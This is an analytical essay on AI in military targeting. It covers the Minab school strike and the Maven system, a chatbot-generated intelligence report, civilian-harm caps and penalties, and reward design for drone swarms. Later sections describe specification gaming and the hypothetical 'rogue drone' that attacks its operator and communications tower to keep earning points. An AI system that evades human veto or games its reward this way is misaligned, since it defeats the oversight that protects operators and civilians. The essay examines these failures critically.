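In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an earlier Bloomberg report, adds that others reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but none updated the database. It also cites a New York Times report that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person, and that targeting staff were using seven-year-old imagery.

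Seven-year-old imagery would date from about 2019, after the walls and the pitch had appeared. If those dates are right, old imagery cannot be the whole explanation. The imagery probably already showed a school, but the entry attached to it still described a naval facility. Someone who expects a military site may mistake a walled yard for a parade ground.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in changes by hand. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies", and the move to its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as authoritative for both target lists and no-strike lists. One wrong entry can therefore put a school on the target list and also leave it off the no-strike list that staff check to avoid bombing one.

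There were earlier lapses in US target record-keeping before Minab. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand outdated targets there.

Staff had only days to prepare before the attack on Iran. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which the officials said compressed the time for finalising targets. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven's output listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took several minutes. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target as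 it moves towards approval, but nobody from Centcom's much-reduced civilian-protection team reviewed this one. According to The New Indian Express, which summarised the Bloomberg investigation, confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. Adding reviewers does not add independent checks if they all rely on the same entry.

The officials said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why. Each group could then reasonably believe that another part of the process was checking the record. US doctrine also offers commanders an optional procedure, target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting on the opening day of a campaign. Centcom did review its targets, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear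 whether Centcom used this procedure.

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's September report gave consistent figures of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. It replaced Bloomberg's June estimate of nearly 200 dead, including 120 children. A separate UN communication in July mentioned at least 168 deaths, but as information received and not as a final count. Iran's own toll is also 168, according to Mail.ru's Russian news report *СМИ назвали ошибки США, приведшие к атаке на школу в Иране*. The number of children hardly varies, so the sources disagree mainly about how many adults died. The 157 is the safest figure to use because it comes from an investigation that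 also broke the total down, but a final toll could be higher.

### "Humans, not AI"

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that people were to blame. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said that analysts had compiled the target list over decades, overlooked changes in the satellite pictures, and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it. He thought AI probably would not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

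The September account supports much of this. People, not software, classified the site and left the classification in place, and no published evidence suggests that a computer-vision model mistook a school for a base. One test is to imagine the same system with perfect data. A correct record would have kept the school off the list, so by that test Minab is a data failure.

But Albergotti wrote before the details of the inquiry came out, and he did not cover the problem the officials describe, which is that people relied on the software for a check it did not perform. His argument about internet searches also undercuts his headline. If a search would have exposed the error, a platform that combines more than 150 inputs without running one lacks a useful safeguard, and it is dangerous for users to think they have it. The stale entry had existed for years, but it led to deaths only when a large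 campaign drew on it and the remaining checks did not catch it.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions have already caught some anomalies. Adding such checks was therefore technically possible within months, though this doesn't settle whether Palantir had a duty to provide them earlier.

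It is unclear whether Maven itself recommended the school. EconoTimes interprets Bloomberg as saying that it did, but the published wording, that the site "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target, could also mean that staff chose it with Maven's help. It is also unclear whether a language model ever processed the Minab entry, and whether a civilian-protection review would have caught the mistake. The sources have their own interests. Officials may prefer to spread the blame across software, staffing and political pressure, and Palantir has an interest in defending its product.

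The report that could settle these points was still unpublished on 23 October 2026. A week earlier, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections. A preliminary internal review found in early March that the US was probably responsible, but by September the US had not publicly accepted responsibility. The UN mission concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime.

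### A report that a chatbot helped to write

In Minab an old record was wrong, but software can also produce new records that are false. On 18 September 2026 CNN, citing four anonymous sources, reported that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of an intelligence report prepared with AI. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went to military officials.

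All four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

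A summary published with The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to the analyst, while most other outlets attribute it to the chatbot. Both can be true, because the analyst adopted and signed off on the chatbot's conclusion. CNN could not determine what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. Nobody outside the military can therefore say whether the intelligence about the manifest was already faulty or the chatbot drew a false conclusion from sound intelligence. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and the other outlets added no new sources.

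The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. An analyst can recognize a chatbot's answer on a screen, but in the standard format it looked like any other report, and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* notes that officials treated it as regular intelligence. If another analyst cites a false report in an assessment, a commander may count the two documents as separate sources, although both rely on the same chatbot answer. If developers take training examples from intelligence reports, as the SKYNET analysts did, a mistaken report can also become a wrong label in the training data.

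The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the services have no common guidelines for catching them. Human review caught this error, but only at the last moment. The officials had one ship to consider, and China would certainly have objected. At Minab, the reviewers had one entry among more than a thousand. The comparison suggests that reviewers scrutinize the cases that look important in advance, but it rests on only two incidents, and near misses become public only if someone catches them and then talks to a reporter.

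### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

Single cases cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less harmful overall. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the casualty monitor Airwars, Shabibi (2026) studied this question in one of the first places where the US used Maven. The Intercept published a version of the study in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

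Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Its developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so differences between the training footage and the local scenery should have been less of a problem there than elsewhere. Shabibi compares the periods before and after Maven arrived, reports that civilian deaths rose, and finds no evidence for its advocates' claim that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified.

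He also describes a case from Syria in which the software detected a vehicle correctly but civilians were killed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the soldiers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. His two friends were killed and he lost an arm. A better detector would also have found the vehicle. The mistake was treating a vehicle near the raid as hostile. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

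The rise in Somalia is harder to interpret because much else changed around the same time. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 US strikes there in Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 in Donald Trump's first four, an increase from 6 a year to about 55. If the average strike had harmed as many civilians as before, the yearly toll would still have risen ninefold without any contribution from software. The toll can rise even while each strike becomes safer, as in the earlier comparison of 50 attacks a year with 37,000.

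The New York Times reported in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, that Trump had also eased the combat rules meant to protect civilians in parts of Somalia. An investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, described in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, used Airwars data on 884 air operations and linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept. A comparison of Somalia before and after December 2017 therefore reflects the combined effect of the software, the rules and the number of strikes.

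One common remedy is to subtract the change in a similar place that did not get the software:

estimated effect = (after − before, with Maven) − (after − before, without Maven)

This comparison works only if the two places would have changed in the same way without Maven. Iraq and Syria cannot be the comparison, because Maven arrived there in the same month. A better design would compare strikes within Somalia made with and without Maven's assistance, under the same rules and against similar targets.

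Dividing the deaths by the number of strikes could hide part of Maven's effect, because software that finds targets faster may be one reason why there are more strikes. If so, it contributed to the additional deaths, even if every strike is as careful as before. The study's finding that nobody has shown a reduction in harm is therefore easier to defend than the suggestion that Maven caused the increase. To test that suggestion, researchers would need to know which strikes Maven assisted, and the US military keeps even their number secret.

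## How limits on civilian harm are set, encoded and loosened

Civilians near a target can die even when every record about the target is correct. Militaries therefore estimate civilian harm before a planned strike and may compare the estimate with a civilian casualty allowance, the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which a commander at a given level may approve the strike. A superior can change this number with one order, without changing the software or its data.

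### Estimating the harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the US method for estimating collateral damage. An analyst draws a circle around the point of impact, whose radius depends on the weapon and how far it may miss. If no civilian buildings or other protected objects are inside the circle, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up to the next of five levels, where requiring the crew to use a particular weapon or set the bomb to explode underground may shrink the circle. On the first three levels, a person standing in the open outside the circle has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.

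Only the fifth level counts people. The analyst looks up how many people a building of that type usually holds at that time of day, and calculates for each building in the circle:

expected casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor for the weapon

Suppose a hypothetical block of flats has 4,000 square feet inside the circle and a casualty factor of 0.25. If the table gives five people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day, the estimate is five casualties at night and two by day. Casualties include the injured and the dead.

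The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders never to treat this figure as a precise casualty count. It leaves out unpredictable passers-by, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. In March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, the officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days.

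Old information also distorts the estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier edition, required imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested a change. The imagery reportedly used for Minab was seven years old and would have exceeded both limits.

The estimate also includes only people whom staff believe to be civilians. If staff mistake a family for fighters, they may expect no civilian casualties, which would put the strike within any limit. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

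Comparing casualty estimates with actual casualties would show how far to trust the estimates. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon do this, and that his team had used old census figures for Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon called its process rigorous and said it regularly updated the method, but considered it impractical to measure how well one estimation tool prevents casualties. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed, because predicted and actual harm had differed. If actual casualties are typically twice the estimate, a limit of 5 estimated casualties typically allows 10 in practice.

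### What the allowance decides

The US version of the allowance was the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. The president or defense secretary could set it for an operation, and if they did not, the regional commander could. If estimated civilian casualties exceeded the cutoff, the strike was classed as "high" and the decision normally went to a more senior level. In the general rule given earlier, exceeding the cutoff removed the strike from *A*, the actions a commander had delegated authority to take alone, but left it in *C*, the actions allowed at all.

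Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a drone operations cell in 2001, traces preset limits on civilian harm to the first night of the war in Afghanistan. A drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards. Some months later, Centcom held a conference to set limits in advance, so that a general with a limit of six could proceed when he saw four people near a target. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. For much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, though Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

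Referring a decision to a senior officer protects civilians only if that officer sometimes refuses. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Centcom, to ask for a limit of 15, and said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". The requests may all have been sound, since officers probably do not wake a general over a weak case. But if Gersten's memory is accurate, having to ask Austin prevented none of those strikes.

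The Pentagon dropped the cutoff in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that the zero limit went far beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods of Airwars said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. Both could be right, since a strict limit may save people near the target but also lengthen a war.

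A numerical limit on civilian deaths also cannot replace the legal test, which depends on the target's military value. An attack that would kill three civilians may be excessive if the target is nearly worthless, and one that would kill 30 may be lawful if the target is important enough.

### Hard caps and soft penalties

A developer could build a limit on civilian deaths into targeting software in two ways. A hard cap rejects every strike whose expected deaths exceed a fixed number. A soft penalty deducts points for each expected death:

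score = value − λ × expected civilian deaths

The software recommends the strike if the score is positive. The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the number of points that one death costs. Three invented targets show the difference:

| Target | Value | Expected deaths | Cap of 5 per strike | Cap of 20 per strike | Score if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | Attack | Attack | 9 |
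| Second | 6 | 8 | Reject | Attack | 2 |
| Third | 4 | 15 | Reject | Attack | −3.5 |
| Expected deaths from the attacks chosen | | | 2 | 25 | 10 |

With a cap of 5, the software recommends only the first target, with 2 expected deaths. If a commander raises the cap to 20, it recommends all three, with 25 expected deaths. The software, data and objective are the same in both cases. The total value of the attacks doubles from 10 to 20, while the expected deaths rise more than twelvefold.

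Changing λ has a similar effect. The software accepts a target when λ is below the target's value divided by its expected deaths. This ratio is 5 for the first target, 0.75 for the second and about 0.27 for the third, so the software accepts only the first at λ = 1 and all three at λ = 0.2. Outsiders may find this change harder to notice, because "λ = 0.2" is harder to understand than "up to 20 civilians".

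With a cap alone, deaths below the cap do not affect the software's choice. Suppose a large bomb would give a value of 10 and kill four people, while a smaller one would give 9.9 and kill nobody. Under a cap of 5, the software chooses the large bomb, although the law requires attackers to choose means that keep civilian harm low. A penalty of λ = 0.5 per death would make it choose the smaller one, but a penalty alone does not limit the number of deaths. With the same penalty, the software would recommend a target worth 100 with 150 expected deaths, because the target still scores 25. Developers can combine the two methods by applying a penalty below a firm cap.

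Neither method limits total civilian deaths. An army that keeps to a cap of 5 expected deaths per strike can carry out 1,000 strikes with 5,000 expected deaths. Planners can also divide an attack on a large site into three strikes with 5 expected deaths each, and all three will pass. A cap of 20 on the whole campaign would have allowed only the first two targets in the table, with 10 expected deaths. The danger is that officers may treat a campaign cap as an allowance to use up.

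### Whether software can judge proportionality

To choose λ, someone has to decide how much military advantage is worth one civilian life. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar who has taken part in target deliberations, told AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow* that it is "definitely possible" to build proportionality into a targeting system. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects that armies using AI for proportionality assessments will end up quantifying how much civilian harm counts as excessive. He describes a model by Tomasz Zurek and colleagues that assigns numerical weights and probabilities to civilian deaths, injuries and damage on one side, and to advantages such as ground gained, disruption of the enemy and the safety of the attacker's own troops on the other.

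One argument for such models is that commanders already weigh a target's value against lives. A commander who attacks the second target in the table, accepting eight deaths for a value of 6, has in effect accepted a λ of at most 0.75. If the number were written down, others could see and challenge it, and two commanders would be less likely to treat similar cases differently.

Opponents reply that military advantage and civilian casualties have no common unit. Vestner quotes the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who likened them to apples and oranges and called comparing them "an art, not science". The US law of war manual takes a milder position, that the comparison is often between unlike quantities and does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis. Experts the International Committee of the Red Cross convened in 2016 did little to clarify what "excessive" means.

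The target values in the table, 10, 6 and 4, have no natural scale, so an engineer could just as well have written 20, 12 and 8. If λ stays at 0.5, the third target then scores 8 − 7.5 = 0.5, and the software recommends an attack it rejected before, even though nothing about the target or the people near it has changed. The engineer can rescale λ too, but has to know the right ratio between λ and the target values, which the experts could not agree on. A target's value also depends on what else the army has destroyed. For example, a bridge matters less once the enemy has no vehicles to drive over it.

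The dispute is therefore mainly about military advantage and how it is compared with civilian harm. Militaries have estimated civilian harm in numbers for years. Software can apply a cap to those estimates without λ and send doubtful strikes to a person, which avoids most of the objection. Most of the objection still applies to software that declares a strike proportionate and leaves nobody to question the weights.

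### The allowances alleged in Gaza

Two Israeli officers told +972 Magazine for its 2024 investigation that, in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked. It had previously allowed none for militants of that rank. Officers also said that the army had on several occasions approved killing more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander.

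The army rejected this account, saying it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after that day but said they remained lawful.

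If Lavender marked 37,000 people, as the officers said, an allowance of 15 civilian deaths for each would permit 555,000 deaths, almost a quarter of Gaza's population. The real toll was far lower because the army did not bomb all those people and most strikes stayed below the allowance, so the allowance itself did not keep the total down. The Times also reported that the army limited the number of civilians its strikes could put at risk to 500 a day, but removed that limit after two days.

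The estimates of how many people were in each house were also unreliable, according to +972. If the army thought half of a neighbourhood had fled, its software counted five people in a house that usually held ten. But families tend to leave together, so many houses would have been either empty or full. A strike on any house that usually held ten would have appeared to meet a limit of five civilian deaths, even if all ten people were still inside.

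### Cuts to civilian protection in the United States

The US military loosened its limits partly by removing the people who worked on them. In 2022, after a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, the Pentagon adopted its first standard programme for reducing civilian harm. About 200 people worked on it, according to ProPublica. Their tasks included mapping where civilians live and move, checking no-strike lists and finding out what went wrong in a strike.

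Early in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the civilian protection programme's staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. Nine chose the first option, and the heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. Centcom warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth made deeper cuts than most of the commanders had accepted.

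Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the programme had gone. Politico reported that staff fell from about 200 to fewer than 40, a cut of at least 80%, according to the Czech site natoaktual.cz. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, though it refilled a handful of posts for the war with Iran. The Pentagon said it was reviewing the structure of these offices and would move their functions into the combatant commands. Members of Congress warned that the cuts might break the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*).

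The Pentagon has shifted some civilian protection work from staff to software. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that it scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* adds that troops now use Maven and another tool, AskSage, to assess where civilians are. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a defence official calling Maven a "better layer of protection". That claim is hard to test without good records of past harm, and the scrapped database would have helped to track such harm.

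More than a dozen current and former national security staff, nearly all anonymous, told ProPublica that the administration had also broadened the categories of target and allowed lower levels of command to authorise lethal force. Hegseth called the old rules of engagement "politically correct and overbearing" and fired the military's top lawyers. Critics of the protection programme argued that the law of war already covered civilians and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate.

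US strikes in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians, a toll the Pentagon later confirmed. That toll does not show how many deaths the cuts caused, because the number of strikes worldwide also rose sharply and two attacks caused most of the Yemen deaths. Crootof blames the Pentagon's targeting process for such mistakes, whether or not AI was involved, and notes that special operations missions in Afghanistan succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering partly reviving the programme, according to ProPublica.

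## How autonomous weapons divide targets among themselves

A limit on civilian harm usually applies to one strike at a time. When several drones or missiles attack together, a person or a program must decide which weapon goes to which target. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem and have studied it since the 1950s. Their standard formula adds up the value of the targets that survive and has no term for the people near them.

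### The assignment formula

Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, describe the usual version. Each target *j* has a value Vⱼ, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon *i* destroys it. The planner sets xᵢⱼ to 1 to send weapon *i* to target *j* and to 0 otherwise, and may use each weapon only once. The best plan minimises

∑ⱼ Vⱼ × ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

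If the weapons hit or miss independently, the product is the chance that a target survives all the weapons sent at it. The sum is the target value the attacker expects to survive.

Take an invented army with two drones, each with a hit chance of 0.8. The first target is worth 10 points and stands beside a market. The second is worth 6 and stands in an open field. Sending one drone to each leaves 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 = 3.2 points of target value, the lowest total possible, so the formula sends a drone to the market. Suppose the developers now add a harm penalty for each shot at the first target:

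| Plan (lower scores are better) | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone to each target | 3.2 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
| Both drones to the first target | 6.4 | 16.4 | 22.4 |
| Both drones to the second target | 10.24 | 10.24 | 10.24 |

If the penalty exceeds 10.24 − 3.2 = 7.04, the software sends both drones to the open field instead. If each expected civilian death subtracts 0.5 points from the score, as in the earlier example of a soft penalty, the software avoids the market only when a shot at the first target is expected to kill more than 14 civilians.

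The 7.04 threshold also depends on how many drones the army has. With one drone, a penalty above 3.2 protects the market, because the drone can usefully strike the field instead. With three drones, the penalty has to exceed 7.8, because a third shot at the field achieves almost nothing. A penalty of 5 is therefore enough for one drone but not for two. An army that buys more drones and leaves its software unchanged may accept more civilian harm without anyone deciding to. A hard rule against striking near the market works the same way for any number of drones.

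Without a penalty, the formula also assigns every available weapon. A third drone would go to the market as well, because a second shot there cuts the target's chance of survival from 20% to 4%, a gain of 1.6 points. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) add the cost of the weapons to the formula in *Distributed Marginal Return*, so an expensive third drone would stay on the ground. They write that better assignment minimises collateral damage, but no term in their objective measures it. The weapon's cost doesn't measure it either, because a drone costs the same whether it hits a market or a field. Efficient assignment may still spare some civilians by reducing the number of explosions.

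Extra constraints can increase the harm. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, observes that an army must be almost certain of hitting some targets, and sets a minimum probability of success for each. If a commander requires a 95% chance of success against the target beside the market, one drone is no longer enough and both must go there. Ahuja and colleagues list several optional constraints, such as the minimum and maximum number of weapons for each target. None concerns civilians, although setting a target's maximum to zero would work as a no-strike rule.

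Some assignment algorithms do account for civilian harm. *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* (Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel, 2016) describes one that achieves the effects a commander asks for with as little excess force and collateral damage as possible. The commander's demand still comes first, so if he wants an 80% chance of destroying both targets, one drone has to strike beside the market, however many people are there.

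Much of this work concerns defence against missiles and drones in flight, where the omission matters less, although falling debris can still cause harm. Computing speed is no longer much of an obstacle. There are about 10²⁶ ways to assign each of 20 weapons to one of 20 targets, yet in 2003 Ahuja and colleagues found nearly optimal plans for 200 weapons and 200 targets within seconds. A reviewer can't compare such a plan with every alternative by hand, but can check the values, penalties and prohibitions used to produce it.

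### Learned coordination

The formula needs every value and hit chance in advance, but in air combat these change from second to second. Many researchers therefore use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several aircraft fight in a simulated battle and receive points for the results. Over many battles, training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. This produces a policy, a function that takes what one aircraft observes and returns its next action. The aircraft may never compute a list of who attacks what, because their individual actions determine how the targets are divided.

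In *DRG-MAPPO*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained such a policy at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and it won 87% of its simulated air battles. The aircraft on a team share points for winning and for each enemy they destroy, and lose points for their own losses. Each aircraft also earns points individually for pointing its nose at a nearby enemy. It can observe itself, its allies, its enemies and missiles. The simulation contains no civilians, so more training in it would not teach the policy to avoid them.

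Limits easily become soft constraints in such a system. Liu and colleagues, for example, only deduct a fixed number of points when an aircraft leaves the operating area. This hardly matters in a simulated dogfight, but US policy requires real autonomous weapons to stay within a set area. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 5 points from one of its policies for a crash or a loss to the enemy, and 0.1 for each shot. The penalty for fifty shots therefore equals the penalty for losing one aircraft, and it is the same wherever the missiles land.

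Developers can also put a hard limit on what a learned policy can choose. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025), a mask removes pointless choices, such as firing at a drone that another interceptor has already destroyed, before the policy picks an action. With the mask, training took a tenth as long. If the system had a hospital's location, the same technique could remove every target near it, and the policy could not choose one regardless of what it had learned.

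Training drones on a shared team score can produce tactics that nobody specified. Suppose a team scores 10 points for a win and loses 1 point for each lost drone. Sacrificing a drone as a decoy then raises the expected score whenever it increases the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, and training may produce this tactic without any instruction about decoys. Similarly, if the simulated enemy never fires near a hospital, drones that hover beside one will survive longer, and training will reinforce the habit of using patients as shields.

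Researchers sometimes make the division of targets sound more spontaneous than it is. Liu and colleagues say they did not explicitly reward focus-fire, in which several aircraft attack the same enemy, but they gave the policy an additional training task about which target to prioritise, designed to encourage focus-fire.

Shared rewards can also make learning harder, because a drone gets the same points whether it helped or not. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), simulated drones with a shared reward learned well on small grids but failed to learn on large ones, where drones with individual rewards succeeded. But individual rewards can undermine coordination. If each drone in the market example scores for its own hits, it expects 8 points from the market and 4.8 from the field, so both go to the market. Developers can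 avoid this by rewarding each drone only for what it adds to the team's result. Once one drone is heading for the market, a second would add 1.6 points there and 4.8 in the field. Mammadov and colleagues use the same idea when their weapons bid for targets.

### The "rogue drone" and specification gaming

The best-known story about a weapon with a badly designed reward describes a test that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's write-up, which Willison (2023) quoted, described a "simulated test" that rewarded a drone for destroying air-defence missile sites but left the final decision on each strike to a human. In this account, the drone attacked the operator because the operator's refusals were costing it points. Gizmodo Australia quoted a further part of the story,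 in which the drone lost points for killing the operator and destroyed the communication tower instead.

The Air Force denied running any such test, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment", though he still considered the outcome plausible.

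The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done. A drone could learn this behaviour only if the simulator contained an operator and a tower, let the drone attack them, and kept awarding points afterwards. Liu and colleagues' air-combat simulation has no operator or tower.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) documents it in a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of AI agents, each sharing its points. The seekers learned to exploit a quirk in the simulated physics by climbing onto boxes and riding them to the hiders' shelter. When the researchers did not deduct points for leaving the playing area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it indefinitely.

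An older case comes from a war game tournament in the early 1980s, for which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat designed fleets with his program Eurisko. Lenat told Malcolm Gladwell for a 2009 article in *The New Yorker* that after the organisers began to score fleets on agility, Eurisko's solution was to sink its own damaged ships. The rule did not account for crews. Neither case involved a real weapon, and armies seldom publish their failed training runs, so outsiders can't tell how often military software does something similar.

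Hamilton's scenario also depends on the drone being allowed to attack when it receives no signal. If it needed a new "go" for each attack, it would gain nothing by destroying the tower. That rule is safer, but it lets an enemy stop the weapon by jamming its radio.

### When drones lose contact

When drones lose contact with each other, they can follow some limits more easily than others. Each drone can obey a ban on striking within 300 metres of a hospital on its own, provided it has an up-to-date map. But if commanders allow a swarm a total of 10 expected civilian deaths and the swarm splits into two halves that cannot communicate, each half may use up the full 10. Commanders could give each half its own allowance of 5 in advance, but then one half could not use what the other has left over.

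In the market example, if there is no harm penalty and the two drones lose contact, each selects a target as if it were alone. Both go to the more valuable target, so two explosions occur beside the market and 6.4 points of target value survive, compared with 3.2 if the drones stay in contact. Isolation can also reduce the harm. With a penalty of 5, both isolated drones go to the field, whereas a connected pair would send one to the market.

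According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, Russian V2U attack drones coordinate through a low-tech system in which each drone's wing colour determines which target it attacks. If a drone sees the one ahead of it miss, it takes over that target. If it only loses sight of the drone ahead, it may still move up out of turn and bring the drones behind it along, so a cloud could change which target a drone attacks.

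Drones may fail to share important information even when their radio links work. In the design by Mammadov and colleagues, the only information that all the agents share about the battlefield is each target's identity and value, so a drone that sees a crowd gather has no separate way to report it. The design also keeps radio traffic low because transmissions can reveal a drone's position. This gives armies a reason to limit communication within their swarms even when nobody is jamming it.

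### Two swarms against each other

A policy trained against one opponent may fail against another. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained a team of simulated drones to catch an evading one. Drones trained this way tend to specialise too much in their current opponent and forget how to deal with earlier ones. Training against a mix of past opponents made the policies more robust. In war, though, the enemy's software is secret, so developers can only guess which opponents to include.

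Two swarms can also escalate a fight that neither side's commanders wanted. Suppose each side's software launches an average of 1.5 drones for every enemy drone it detects. Each round of response and counter-response multiplies the number by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so after five rounds a single false alarm becomes about 58 drones. If one side launches only half a drone per detection, the factor falls to 0.75 and the exchange shrinks until it stops. Either side could test its own rule against a scripted enemy and find nothing wrong. A limit on how many drones the software may launch without a human decision would stop the growth, as long as commanders do not raise it during the fight.

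### What armies have fielded

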